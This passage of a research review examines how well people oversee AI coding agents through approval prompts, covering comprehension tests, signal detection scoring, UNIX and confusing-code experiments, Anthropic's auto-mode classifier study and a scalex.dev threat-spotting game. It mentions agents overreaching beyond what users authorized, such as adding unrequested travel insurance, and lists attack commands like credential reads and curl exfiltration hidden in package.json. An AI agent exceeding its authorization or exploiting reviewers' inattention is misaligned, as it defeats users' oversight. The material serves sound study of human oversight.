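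Yan then gave the same information to a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, using 20 tools to refine the instructions and the other 100 to test the model. It identified the main action of 90% of the test tools, but its full set of action labels matched the human labels for only 69%. For about 21 of the 100 tools, the model recognized the main action but missed a secondary one or added one that the people hadn't chosen. Many side effects would appear as secondary actions, such as sending invitations when a tool creates an event.

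Yan also simulated a rule forbidding a certain kind of action. Because of labeling errors, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but increased unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The model was often confident when it was wrong, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. The set of tools was deliberately difficult, so these rates don't estimate how often the model would fail on everyday tools.

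A more basic problem is that the three people labeled the tools without running them or reading their code, so nobody checked the labels against the tools' behavior. Their agreement shows that they understood the descriptions in the same way, but it doesn't show that the descriptions were complete. If a calendar tool's description doesn't mention that it e-mails guests, all three people and the model can label it "create", and the guests will still get the e-mails. Yan notes that no central authority verifies MCP descriptions, and concludes that the labeling software isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

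### What skill descriptions leave out

Users also read descriptions when they install skills, which are packages of instructions that teach an agent a particular task. The description is often the skill's main file, which also instructs the agent. Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, searched 878 main files from cybersecurity skills for wording that could help a reader know what to expect.

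Most files (92.1%) named the inputs, tools or other things the skill relies on. Fewer named the output (63.0%) or mentioned limits on what the skill covers (51.4%). Only 19.0% contained signs of an example, such as a sample task or result, and 20 files (2.3%) had all four kinds of information.

Wen counted headings and phrases with an automatic search, didn't check the results by hand, and didn't test whether readers understood the files. A heading called "Scope" could count as information about limits even if the text below it was useless. The percentages are therefore rough and don't measure how many users would predict a skill's behavior correctly.

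Wen also examined six skills for analyzing network traffic to see whether a reader could set up a simple first test from the description alone. Only one included a concrete example of its output. For the other five, Wen had to read the accompanying code to find details such as the command that starts the analysis or the fields in the result.

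## How researchers measure whether people understand a proposed action

Wen's search showed that most skill descriptions lack an example, but it did not measure what readers expect the skills to do. That requires testing people, and the result depends heavily on the kind of test. Whether a user approves or denies a prompt doesn't show whether they understood it, because they may understand it and approve it carelessly, or deny it because they misunderstood it.

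### Attention and comprehension in the 2012 Android study

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) used an online survey of 308 Android users and interviews with 25 others to measure separately whether people noticed, understood and acted on permission warnings. At the time, Android phones showed users a list of permissions, such as "Read calendar events", before they installed an app, and users could accept the whole list or cancel. The researchers used a model in which a warning works only if people notice, understand, believe, care about and act on it.

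In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People may overstate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched the interview participants install a coupon app on their own phones. After each participant left the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it. Of the 24 people they could assess, four had looked at the permissions, ten hadn't looked but knew that the page listed them, and ten didn't know that it did.

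Comprehension was also low. Only eight of 302 survey respondents answered all three multiple-choice questions correctly. In the interviews, participants explained the permissions of an app they had recently used, and on average 39% of their explanations were correct. When the researchers asked whether that app could send text messages without the user's knowledge, nine of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. One woman correctly repeated the researchers' explanation of the text-message permission, then said that her app, which had that permission, couldn't send texts.

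Five interview participants could describe in detail a time they had refused an app because of its permissions. Yet one of them couldn't explain any permission correctly in the test, and another explained only two of seven. If researchers had counted only refusals, they would have concluded that the warnings had informed both participants.

### What each kind of test can show

Take the shop's query `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2024-01-01'`, in a database where deletions cascade. A researcher could test a reader in five ways:

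| Test | Question to the reader | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "How many rows will each table have afterward?" | Whether she can work out the effect | Whether she would have tried without being asked |
| Multiple choice | "Which of these tables will lose rows?" | Particular misunderstandings, quickly and in large groups | Misunderstandings the researcher didn't list, and lucky guesses |
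| Free explanation, scored by experts | "What will this query do?" | Misunderstandings nobody expected | Knowledge she has but doesn't mention |
| Decision | "Allow or deny?" | What she would do | Her reasons |
| Self-rating | "How well do you understand this, from 1 to 7?" | How sure she feels | Whether she is right |

Asking participants to predict what a database query will do comes closest to testing the understanding they need to approve an action, and researchers can check the answers by running the query on a copy of the database. But a question that names the `orders` table hints that the query may affect it. Participants also need to see the schema, since otherwise the test measures how well they guess.

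Multiple-choice results depend on the options. Felt and colleagues wrote two questions about the same permission, "Read SMS or MMS". One had a single correct option, and 24 of 77 people answered it correctly. The other had two correct options, and none of 54 people chose exactly those two. Across the survey, 21% of answers were fully correct, but 53% included at least one correct option. The researchers also had to correct their answer key, because they had assumed that the camera permission didn't cover existing photos, then discovered that any app could view and delete those without permission.

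When interview participants explained permissions in their own words, they revealed errors that the survey's multiple-choice options didn't cover. One participant thought that access to his contacts included his passwords, because the permission appeared under the heading "Personal information". Neither format was consistently easier. For the internet permission, 15 of 22 explanations were correct, compared with 12 of 109 survey answers. For the contacts permission, none of the 11 explanations were correct, compared with 11 of 86 survey answers. These differences can't be attributed to format alone, because the two groups differed and only the interview participants were looking at a familiar app.

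Asking participants to allow or deny an action comes closest to what users do with real agents, but researchers also need to ask a comprehension question. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four approval interfaces and scored decisions and comprehension separately.

### Why self-ratings run high

People tend to think they can explain how things work in more detail than they can, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original experiment by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated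 their understanding again.

In Rozenblit and Keil's studies, participants rated their understanding higher before they tried to explain something than afterward. The difference was 0.49 standard deviations, according to a later calculation from two of the studies. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

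People can know how to use a command without knowing the mechanism, which they need to predict what it will change. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse these two kinds of knowledge. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker "works" usually wants to know how to connect it, not how radio waves carry the sound. Similarly, a developer who runs `npm run build` every day may rate her understanding of it highly because she knows when to use it, even though she hasn't read the `build` entry for months.

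Training doesn't stop people from overestimating what they understand. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not their ability to explain everyday devices. Having an agent at hand might make the problem worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* proposes that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

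These experiments dealt with devices, policies and historical events, so how much people overestimate their understanding of shell commands is unknown. The drop in ratings also shows only that people became less confident, and their lower ratings may still be too high. A researcher can adapt the method to approval prompts by asking users to rate their understanding of a command, write down what it will change, and rate their understanding again. The researcher can then check both ratings against the written answer.

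### Why a catch rate needs a second number

The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer denies. A reviewer who denies everything has a catch rate of 100% but stops the agent from doing any work, so researchers also need to know how often a reviewer denies harmless actions.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. Let H be the share of dangerous actions denied and F the share of harmless ones denied. Then:

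- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the reviewer separates dangerous actions from harmless ones, and a d′ of 0 means she denies both equally often. The criterion measures her general leaning, and is negative if she tends to deny actions and positive if she tends to approve them.

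Suppose two reviewers, Mira and Tom, each judge 100 dangerous and 100 harmless actions:

| | Mira | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions denied (H) | 90% | 66% |
| Harmless actions denied (F) | 70% | 20% |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.41 |
| z(F) | 0.52 | −0.84 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.76 | 1.25 |
| Criterion c | −0.90 | 0.21 |

Mira catches more dangerous actions, but mainly because she denies most actions. Tom is better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. The formulas make the simplifying assumption that a reviewer's impressions of danger follow bell curves of equal width for dangerous and harmless actions.

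A reviewer who denies everything has an H and an F of 100%, and z is infinite at 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of denials and 1 to the number of actions. With 100 actions of each kind, both corrected rates are 100.5/101, so d′ is 0, as it should be for someone who makes no distinction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones.

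The meaning of c's sign depends on what the researcher treats as the signal. A negative c means a readiness to reject in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which is about language models as overseers, but a readiness to accept in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which is about people taking advice from AI.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that overall accuracy can hide such leanings. In a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless actions, a reviewer who denies 90% of the dangerous actions and 40% of the harmless ones is right 75% of the time. A second reviewer who denies 60% of the dangerous actions and 10% of the harmless ones is also right 75% of the time. Both have a d′ of 1.53, but the second lets through four times as many dangerous actions.

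A low d′ also doesn't show why people performed poorly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the relevant cues are available to an overseer and whether she can detect them. If a prompt doesn't mention that deletions cascade, an expert may do as badly as a beginner.

### Scoring confidence

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Researchers often assess it by asking people for the probability that each of their answers is right, then calculating the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

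Suppose two users each predict the effects of four commands and get three right. One says she is 75% sure every time:

(3 × 0.25² + 0.75²)/4 = 0.19

The other says he is 95% sure every time:

(3 × 0.05² + 0.95²)/4 = 0.23

His score is worse because he was almost certain of his wrong answer, like the user who is sure that `rm` will put her videos in the Trash.

The Brier score also improves when people get more answers right. A user who is 95% sure and right 95% of the time scores about 0.05, which is lower (better) than the score of a user who is 75% sure and right 75% of the time, although both are equally well calibrated. If a new interface lowers the score, researchers should also compare average confidence with the share of correct answers before concluding that the interface improved calibration.

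### When dangerous requests are rare

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 5 of them dangerous, and Tom reviews them all with his catch rate of 66% and false denial rate of 20%.

| | Denied | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 3.3 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Harmless | 199 | 796 | 995 |
| Total | 202.3 | 797.7 | 1,000 |

Only 3.3 of his 202.3 denials (1.6%) stop something dangerous. He refuses about 60 harmless requests for each dangerous one he stops. If he learns that his suspicions are usually wrong, he may start to approve more requests, which would lower his catch rate.

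Tom's reviewing reduces the risk. About 1 in 470 of the requests he approves is dangerous, compared with 1 in 200 of all requests. But judged by the share of correct decisions, he looks worse (80%) than a user who approves everything without reading the prompts (99.5%).

Lowering false denials would help a lot. If Tom denied only 2% of harmless requests and still caught 66% of the dangerous ones, about 14% of his denials would be justified.

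In a test where half the requests are dangerous, 77% of Tom's denials would be justified at his original rates. Hossain and colleagues used this even split and acknowledge that reviewers who rarely see violations may behave differently. If dangerous requests were rarer, a smaller share of Tom's denials would be justified even at the same rates, and his rates could also change.

### What limits these studies

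**Simulated stakes.** A participant who approves the deletion of an invented company's database loses nothing. Paying participants for correct decisions would give them a reason to be careful, but a different one from the risk of losing their own photos. Participants may also be less distracted than real users. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a real user has to pursue her own goal while overseeing the agent. These two differences could push the results in opposite directions.

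People look harder for danger if they know the study is about danger. Felt and colleagues introduced themselves as computer science students and didn't say they studied security until the end. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, measured perceived, behavioral and effective oversight separately. One programmer in that study put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, and another checked more thoroughly after suspecting a trap.

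Researchers can avoid making participants suspicious by showing each one a single dangerous action hidden among ordinary ones. The blogger Willison explains that Anthropic's 13.6% catch rate came from such a test, with 1,053 testers. But with one dangerous action per person, researchers can't tell whether about 143 testers would have caught almost any dangerous command or every tester had roughly a one-in-seven chance. Testing staff would help a company find good reviewers only in the first case.

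The 13.6% also doesn't show whether the testers failed to recognize danger or were strongly inclined to approve. Suppose they denied 1% of the harmless commands, a made-up figure. Their pooled d′ would be 1.23, close to Tom's, so they would be about as good as Tom at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. But their c would be 1.71, so they would need much stronger evidence than Tom before denying a command.

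Using a scripted agent makes comparisons fair because everyone sees the same actions, but participants lack much of what a user knows about her own task. The user with the holiday videos knows which clips she hasn't copied yet. A participant playing her role has to be told this in the instructions, which hints at what to look for. A script may also leave out the agent's reply to a question, or the next command it would try after a denial.

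Yan gave participants 18 fixed actions and classified 7 of them as overreach, including adding $12 travel insurance to a trip and calling the airport to confirm a flight. Some travelers would be glad of either, so participants might disagree with Yan about which actions were wrong. Yan later asked them to mark each action that had run as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Their answers provide a second standard for judging approvals, but not denials, because participants weren't asked about actions that hadn't run.

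People can disagree even about whether a shell command is dangerous. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on an online game with about 40,000 plays, and its author concedes that several prompts were ambiguous. One involved access to `.zshrc`, a file of shell settings. Reading this file exposes secrets if the user keeps access keys in it, and is less risky otherwise. A player who approved the command may have been thinking of her own computer, where approving it would have been reasonable.

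## Experiments on how well people read commands, queries and code

In the late 1980s, the psychologist Stephanie Doane and her colleagues began testing how students learn UNIX, the operating system that most macOS and Linux shell commands come from. They wanted to know how beginners become experts, but their tests used the kind of commands that agents now propose. Later researchers tested how well programmers predict what a few lines of code will do.

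### Students who knew the commands but couldn't combine them

*Expertise in a Computer Operating System* (Doane, Pellegrino and Klatzky, 1990) compared UNIX users at three levels of experience. It examined how they pictured the system, how they performed on tasks that involved understanding and writing commands, and how expertise developed over time. *Action Planning* (Doane, Kintsch and Polson) describes the command-writing tasks in more detail. The novices had used UNIX for eight months on average, the intermediates for two years and the experts for five. All had taken a course that taught them to connect commands and required them to do so for homework.

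The researchers described a goal and asked for the shortest command that would achieve it. Some goals needed one command, and some needed several unrelated ones. The hardest needed several commands connected, usually by a pipe (`|`), so that each worked on the output of the one before.

The order of connected commands can change what they show. If the file `guests` lists 200 guests in the order they signed up, `sort guests | head` sorts all 200 alphabetically and shows the first ten. `head guests | sort` takes the ten guests who signed up first and shows only those, in alphabetical order.

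Only the experts could write the connected commands, although the novices and intermediates could write the parts separately. The connected commands were as long as the sets of unrelated ones, so length doesn't explain the difference.

Doane, Polson and Kintsch (1990) wrote in *Design Issues for Graphical UNIX User Interfaces* that users need more than five years of experience to begin composing new, complex commands fluently. The comparison of the three groups can't establish that threshold so precisely, because it leaves a gap between intermediates with two years of experience and experts with five.

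Experts and novices also organized their knowledge of UNIX differently. In *Unix system mental models and Unix system expertise* (1989), thirty computer science and engineering students sorted UNIX terms by similarity and drew a graph of how the terms were related. The experts best represented the higher levels of the system, while the novices' knowledge centered on its concrete parts.

### Which hints helped

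In a second paper, *Action Planning*, Doane, McNamara and colleagues (1991) tried to find out what the less experienced users were missing. They gave 22 students 21 tasks that required connected commands. The paper's statistics imply that ten of the students were novices, eight intermediates and four experts. After each wrong answer, the experimenter handed the student a card naming the type of error, and the screen showed a hint. Each task had nine hints in a fixed order, and the last one gave the answer.

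In one task, students had to format the text in a file called `ATT2` and store the result in `ATT1`. The answer was `nroff -ms ATT2 > ATT1`, where `nroff` is an old formatting program.

| What the hint gave | Example | Whom it helped most |
|---|---|---|
| The command | `nroff -ms` formats a file | Novices and intermediates |
| The general idea | A special symbol sends output to a file | Experts |
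| The symbol | `>` sends output to a file | Novices, and intermediates to a lesser degree |
| A reminder of all the parts | `nroff -ms` and `>` | Experts |
| The order | First format `ATT2`, then send the result to `ATT1` | Novices and intermediates |

Many novices and intermediates still couldn't write the command when they were shown all its parts. Hints about the order helped them considerably but barely helped the experts.

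The researchers also scored what each attempt showed about the student's knowledge. Scores were highest for the names and options of commands and lowest for how particular commands can be connected. For example, `sort` accepts input from another command, but `ls`, which lists files, doesn't.

Doane and colleagues think that putting the parts in order overloads working memory, because a student has to remember what each step produces while planning the next. As evidence, they report that the less experienced students dropped or swapped many more symbols than the experts did, and that these errors fell markedly once a hint gave the order of the parts.

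These findings are based on small numbers. The paper reports only the first four of the 21 tasks, and the difference between the groups' overall knowledge scores narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The scoring was also strict, so some commands counted as failures would have worked. For example, a student who wrote `sort file1 > temp; head temp > file2` instead of `sort file1 | head > file2` got no credit, although both put the same ten lines in `file2`.

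Doane, Sohn and Adams (1994), in *Learning from Instruction*, found that on the tasks requiring the most new knowledge, novices reached perfect scores only after the hint that contained the answer. That analysis covers six of the students, only two of them novices.

It is less clear whether novices mainly lack knowledge or memory capacity. Doane, Mannes and colleagues (1992), in *Modeling user action planning*, reproduced important features of novice and intermediate performance by removing knowledge from a computer model of an expert. But Sohn and Doane (1997), in *Cognitive Constraints on Computer Problem-Solving Skills*, found that novices given the missing knowledge also needed help that reduced the load on their memory. Both explanations may be right, since someone who knows a combination well has less to keep in mind.

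### From writing a command to reading one

A user who approves an agent's command doesn't have to choose its parts or put them in order, so she may understand a command she couldn't have written. We therefore can't infer from the UNIX experiments what share of novices would misread a pipeline (a series of commands connected by pipes).

People can also use a command routinely without being able to explain it. *Computer knowledge representation of users of command language-based interfaces*, a thesis about users of MS-DOS and the Apple Macintosh, found that people could do things they couldn't put into words, and could also describe things they couldn't do. A test of one skill is therefore a poor substitute for a test of the other.

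Reading a pipeline does share one difficulty with writing it, which is keeping track of what each step passes on. Suppose a folder holds 30 nightly backups, and the user has asked the agent to keep only the ten newest. The agent proposes:

`ls -t | tail -n +11 | xargs rm`

`ls -t` lists the files from newest to oldest, `tail -n +11` passes on everything from the eleventh line on, and `xargs rm` deletes those files. The command removes the 20 oldest backups, as the user wanted. If the agent writes `ls -tr` instead, the list runs from oldest to newest, and the same steps delete the 20 newest backups.

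A prompt that explained each part separately would read almost the same in both cases. The user would still have to keep track of the sorted list from the first step to the last, the kind of work the less experienced students found hard. If the results for writing apply to reading, a sentence such as "deletes the 20 newest backups" would help her more than a glossary of `ls`, `tail` and `xargs`.

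Database queries can have the same structure. The shop's query deletes every customer whose number is `NOT IN` a second table, so a user has to work out what the inner query returns and then what the outer one does with it. Beginners who know both halves would plausibly have trouble with the combination, but the UNIX experiments didn't include SQL, so they give no error rate for it.

Regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to find matching text, are even more compact because many of their characters have special meanings. A dot stands for any single character, so the pattern `2024.01` matches `2024-01`, which the writer probably intended, and also `2024101`, which could be part of an invoice number.

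Even regular shell users can be unsure what a regex does. In *ShellVis*, Horowitz and Heer (2026) asked seven people with 1 to 20 years of shell experience to complete four tasks, which included reading a complex pipeline and repairing a faulty script that deletes folders. One participant said, "I think I kind of know what that regex does, but I'm not sure". He noticed his own uncertainty, but Horowitz and Heer didn't count how often participants misread an expression.

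### Small patterns that mislead programmers

Researchers have measured reading errors more directly in ordinary program code. *Understanding misunderstandings in source code* (Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues, 2017) studied "atoms of confusion", tiny pieces of code that often make programmers misjudge what a program does. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) reports that the candidates came from deliberately obscure code, such as winning entries in a contest for unreadable C programs. Then 73 participants worked out by hand what short snippets would do. Some snippets contained a suspected atom, and others did the same thing more plainly.

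The placement of an increment, an instruction that adds 1 to a number, is a typical example. If `a` is 3, the C statement `b = a++` sets `b` to 3 and then raises `a` to 4. A reader may think `b` becomes 4. The code `b = a; a = a + 1;` has the same effect and is harder to misread.

Participants made significantly more mistakes with the confusing versions. Langhout and Aniche (2021) report in *Atoms of Confusion in Java* that in a second experiment by the same group, which used longer programs, the 43 participants also had higher error rates when the code contained confusing patterns.

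Langhout and Aniche then adapted 14 of the patterns to Java and tested 132 computer science students. The students wrote down the output of each snippet, according to *Investigating the Perception and Effects of Misunderstandings in Java Code*, the thesis behind that paper. Seven of the patterns led to significantly more errors than the plain versions, making mistakes between 2.7 and 56 times more likely. These ratios alone don't show how often students were wrong. For example, an error rate grows by a factor of 2.7 whether it rises from 2% to 5.4% or from 30% to 81%.

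The students also compared the two versions of each snippet. For ten of the 14 patterns, they judged the version with the pattern more confusing or less readable. This suggests that people can often recognize confusing code when they see a clearer alternative beside it. An approval prompt usually shows only one version of a command, so the user has nothing to compare it with.

Such patterns are common in widely used programs. In *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018), Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues searched 14 popular open-source C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), and found the 15 known patterns millions of times. Experienced developers evidently write them. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites a survey in which most programmers recognized certain patterns as confusing but were often reluctant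 to rewrite working code.

These experiments excluded code whose result depends on chance, an API or behavior the language doesn't define. Everything participants needed was therefore in the snippet or the rules of the language, and they still made mistakes. Someone reviewing `npm run build` or a request to a calendar service can make the same kind of mistake, and can also be wrong because the text doesn't include everything that determines the result.

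Small details in shell commands can also mislead readers, such as a missing pair of quotation marks or `>` in place of `>>`. These details resemble atoms of confusion, but the C and Java experiments can't show how many people would misread them.

### What the RACONTEUR study measured

Software could explain commands to people who have trouble reading them. *RACONTEUR* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this with a language model, intended for security analysts who check suspicious commands. The tool describes each step of a shell command, summarizes the overall effect and lists what an attacker might want to achieve.

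One example in the paper shows why analysts might want such help. A harmless command checks whether a server is working, and a malicious one gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Both open a network connection in the same way and redirect input and output through it. An analyst who recognized only the general structure of the command could easily confuse the two.

For the user study, 52 computer science students answered questions about commands and explanations. About a third (35%) described their shell skills as elementary, which generally meant up to three years of experience. The students saw explanations from RACONTEUR and three general-purpose models, and they did three things:

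- They rated from 1 to 5 how much an explanation helped them understand a command's details and intent, and decide whether it was malicious.
- They compared explanations with a reference answer and rated their correctness on the same scale.
- They chose between pairs of explanations and gave reasons for their choice.

The first two parts used 20 malicious and 20 harmless commands. RACONTEUR received the highest ratings for malicious commands, while GPT-4 was rated slightly higher for detail and correctness on harmless ones. Students liked detailed, clearly formatted explanations and explicit warnings.

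None of these questions measured comprehension. The researchers didn't ask students to predict what a command would change, and they didn't compare students who had an explanation with students who had none. A high rating means only that a student felt the explanation helped, and such self-ratings tend to be high.

The paper does test whether the explanations help to identify malicious commands, but on a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rather than on people. With RACONTEUR's explanations, the model recognized 79.2% of the malicious commands, and 83.7% of the commands it flagged were malicious. These figures and its overall accuracy of 81.8% imply that it also flagged about 16% of the harmless commands. The result shows that the explanations contain useful information, but not how a person would use it, since people, unlike a model, might get bored with a long explanation or skip to the end.

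Deng and colleagues assume that a plain-language explanation lets an analyst understand a command and judge whether it is malicious. This may well be true of trained analysts, but an experiment would have to establish that it is also true of the users of an ordinary agent.

### What experience changes

Experience helps people combine commands, but years of use are a rough measure of it. Doane and colleagues followed students over time and found that most became more expert but some lost skill, depending on how they used the system. Several of Horowitz and Heer's participants said they constantly had to look things up, often because they didn't use the shell enough to remember the details. A developer who learned the shell ten years ago but rarely uses it may read a pipeline less well than a student who used one last week.

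The review *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) says that novices typically rely on superficial cues, while experts understand how the parts of a system behave and what they are for. It also contains the argument that these differences matter only in extended work on large, difficult problems, and not in experiments. That is hard to reconcile with the UNIX results, where connecting just two or three commands separated experts from everyone else.

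A command's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. A list of ten files to delete is long, but users can easily check it one name at a time. `b = a++` is difficult despite having only five characters without the spaces, and the UNIX students had more trouble with connected commands than with unrelated ones of the same length. A prompt that warned users only about long commands would therefore miss many difficult ones.

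Users who know a command may still not know what it does on a particular computer. *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization* (2020) examined shortcuts that users had published on GitHub and found that they often redefine a command with different default options. For example, a user may set up `rm` so that it always asks before deleting a file. Bash normally ignores such shortcuts when it runs scripts, so an agent's `rm` may delete the file at once, even though the user expects to be asked first.

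The experiments gave participants more of this context than an approval prompt usually does. In the study of hints, a list of all the files stayed on the screen. Experts could rely on their general knowledge because the researchers had supplied the local facts. Without those facts, an expert's main advantage may be knowing what to look up.

### People without software training

No published experiment seems to have asked people without software training to predict what shell commands will do. Even research on programmers' use of the shell is scarce. Horowitz and Heer say they could not find formal studies of the difficulties people have with shell scripts.

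The "novices" in the UNIX experiments were technical students who had already completed a course on the subject, so they knew far more than the user with the holiday videos. In *Cognitive representations of DOS commands as a function of expertise*, Snyder and Lewis studied users closer to her level. They had naive, novice and intermediate users rate how similar various DOS commands were, and used the ratings to map how each group linked the commands. But a user could correctly judge that the commands for deleting a file and deleting a folder are similar without knowing whether either deletion can be undone. *Knowledge Structures Involved in Comprehending Computer Documentation* analyzed the trouble five novices had with UNIX manuals, which suggests that giving beginners the documentation may not solve the problem.

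Untrained users would probably do worse than those students on pipelines, since they lack both the vocabulary and practice in tracking intermediate results. This is less certain for commands that contain a familiar folder name, because a lay user may guess the effect from the name alone, as the owner of the videos did. No study supports a particular percentage for either case.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether people can predict what a command will delete. They could show people a list of files and a command, ask them to mark the files that would be gone afterward, and check the answers by running the command on a copy of the folder. Testing the backup command with and without the `r` in `ls -tr` would show whether people had followed the steps or had only recognized that something would be deleted.

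## Experiments and usage logs on approving shell commands

Participants in the UNIX and Java experiments only had to work out what a command or piece of code did. A user whose agent stops for approval is usually busy with something else, and there is little research on how people decide in that situation. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), no earlier study had looked at how developers understand and decide on a coding agent's individual requests. Two large datasets do show how often people stop dangerous shell commands, one from Anthropic's study of paid testers and the other from the browser game on scalex.dev.

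### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired its 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which recruited them for "a coding study". They worked in an environment created only for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen changed.

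Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) denied the command and 910 approved it. With so many testers, chance would shift that share by only about two percentage points either way, so any doubts about it have to be about how the experiment was set up.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, which blocked 937 of them. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers denied 6 that auto mode had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

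| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' denials to auto mode's would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943. Testers denied 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. They were therefore a poor backup for auto mode, at least under these conditions. A person who saw only the few prompts that a classifier let through might pay more attention to each.

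### How much habituation explains

Testers denied the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's denial rate did not change with session length.

Habituation, the fall in attention that comes from seeing many similar prompts, seems to contribute to this, but habituation during the session can't be the main cause. If the testers had kept up their early catch rate throughout, about 83% would still have approved the command. Testers may also have been habituated before the study began, from clicking through prompts at work every day.

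The fall may have more than one cause. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap, and the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest. If so, some of them would have done badly at the fifth prompt too.

Fewer prompts would probably help, but the gain may be limited. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a sandbox cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%, so a user who would have seen 50 prompts would see 8. If she behaved like the testers, her catch rate would rise from about 5% to no more than about 17%. Anthropic gives no figures on whether users caught more after the change.

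Anthropic recorded only whether each tester approved the command. It published no response times or test of comprehension, so the results don't show whether the testers who approved hadn't read the command, hadn't understood it, or had understood it but didn't care because the files weren't theirs.

### What Anthropic left out, and what it had to gain

Anthropic calls the commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them, so nobody else can judge how clear the danger was. It also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers denied, so nobody can calculate how well they told the two apart. It is also unclear how much experience the testers had with shell commands. They are "professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in the caption of a chart that Willison describes. The difference matters because someone who tests websites for a living may rarely use a shell.

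Anthropic published the results in the same post where it made auto mode the default, and it had commercial reasons to prefer that outcome. It reports there that customers on its business plans who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), and that auto mode makes its newer models more practical to leave running for hours. Anthropic chose to compare its classifier with people who had nothing at stake, though its commercial interest is no reason to think it miscounted.

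Anthropic had been more cautious in March, when it tested the classifier on 52 actions from its own employees' sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the employee authorized. The classifier missed 17% of them. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The August study could not test this because it had no group of careful reviewers. The August post still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people do much better than 13.6% when the system is their own and they know that a mistake would do serious damage.

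### A game in which every third command is a threat

scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* invited readers to test how well they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones under time pressure. In the browser game, the player is in charge of an imaginary coding agent for 60 seconds. Some commands are routine, such as `git status`, which lists changed files. Others are attacks, such as `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints the keys to a cloud account. After a mistake, the game freezes for a couple of seconds.

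People played more than 40,000 times and made about 409,000 decisions. That is roughly ten decisions per play, or one every six seconds. The average player missed a third of the threats, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of threat:

| Kind of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Openly destructive | `rm -rf /` | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a task that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
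| Sending data out or running foreign code | Contacting an unknown online service | 33.4% |
| Reading things outside the task | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | 35.0% |

A player can recognize `rm -rf /` as dangerous from its reputation. The credentials command only prints a file, and is dangerous because of what the file contains and where the agent might send it next. A player who knows `cat` but not the `.aws` folder could correctly explain what the command does without noticing the threat.

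Players did worst on `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. The effect of an `npm run` command depends on an entry in `package.json`, and the game showed this entry in the agent's history, just above the prompt. The entry started an ordinary analysis program and then used `curl`, a tool for contacting web addresses, to send the output to an outside service. The game had three threats of this type, and players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran foreign code.

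The information was therefore on the screen, but most players approved anyway. scalex.dev suggests they didn't read the history closely. That is likely with six seconds per decision, but some may have read the line without knowing what the `curl` part did. The game, like Anthropic's study, recorded only the decision.

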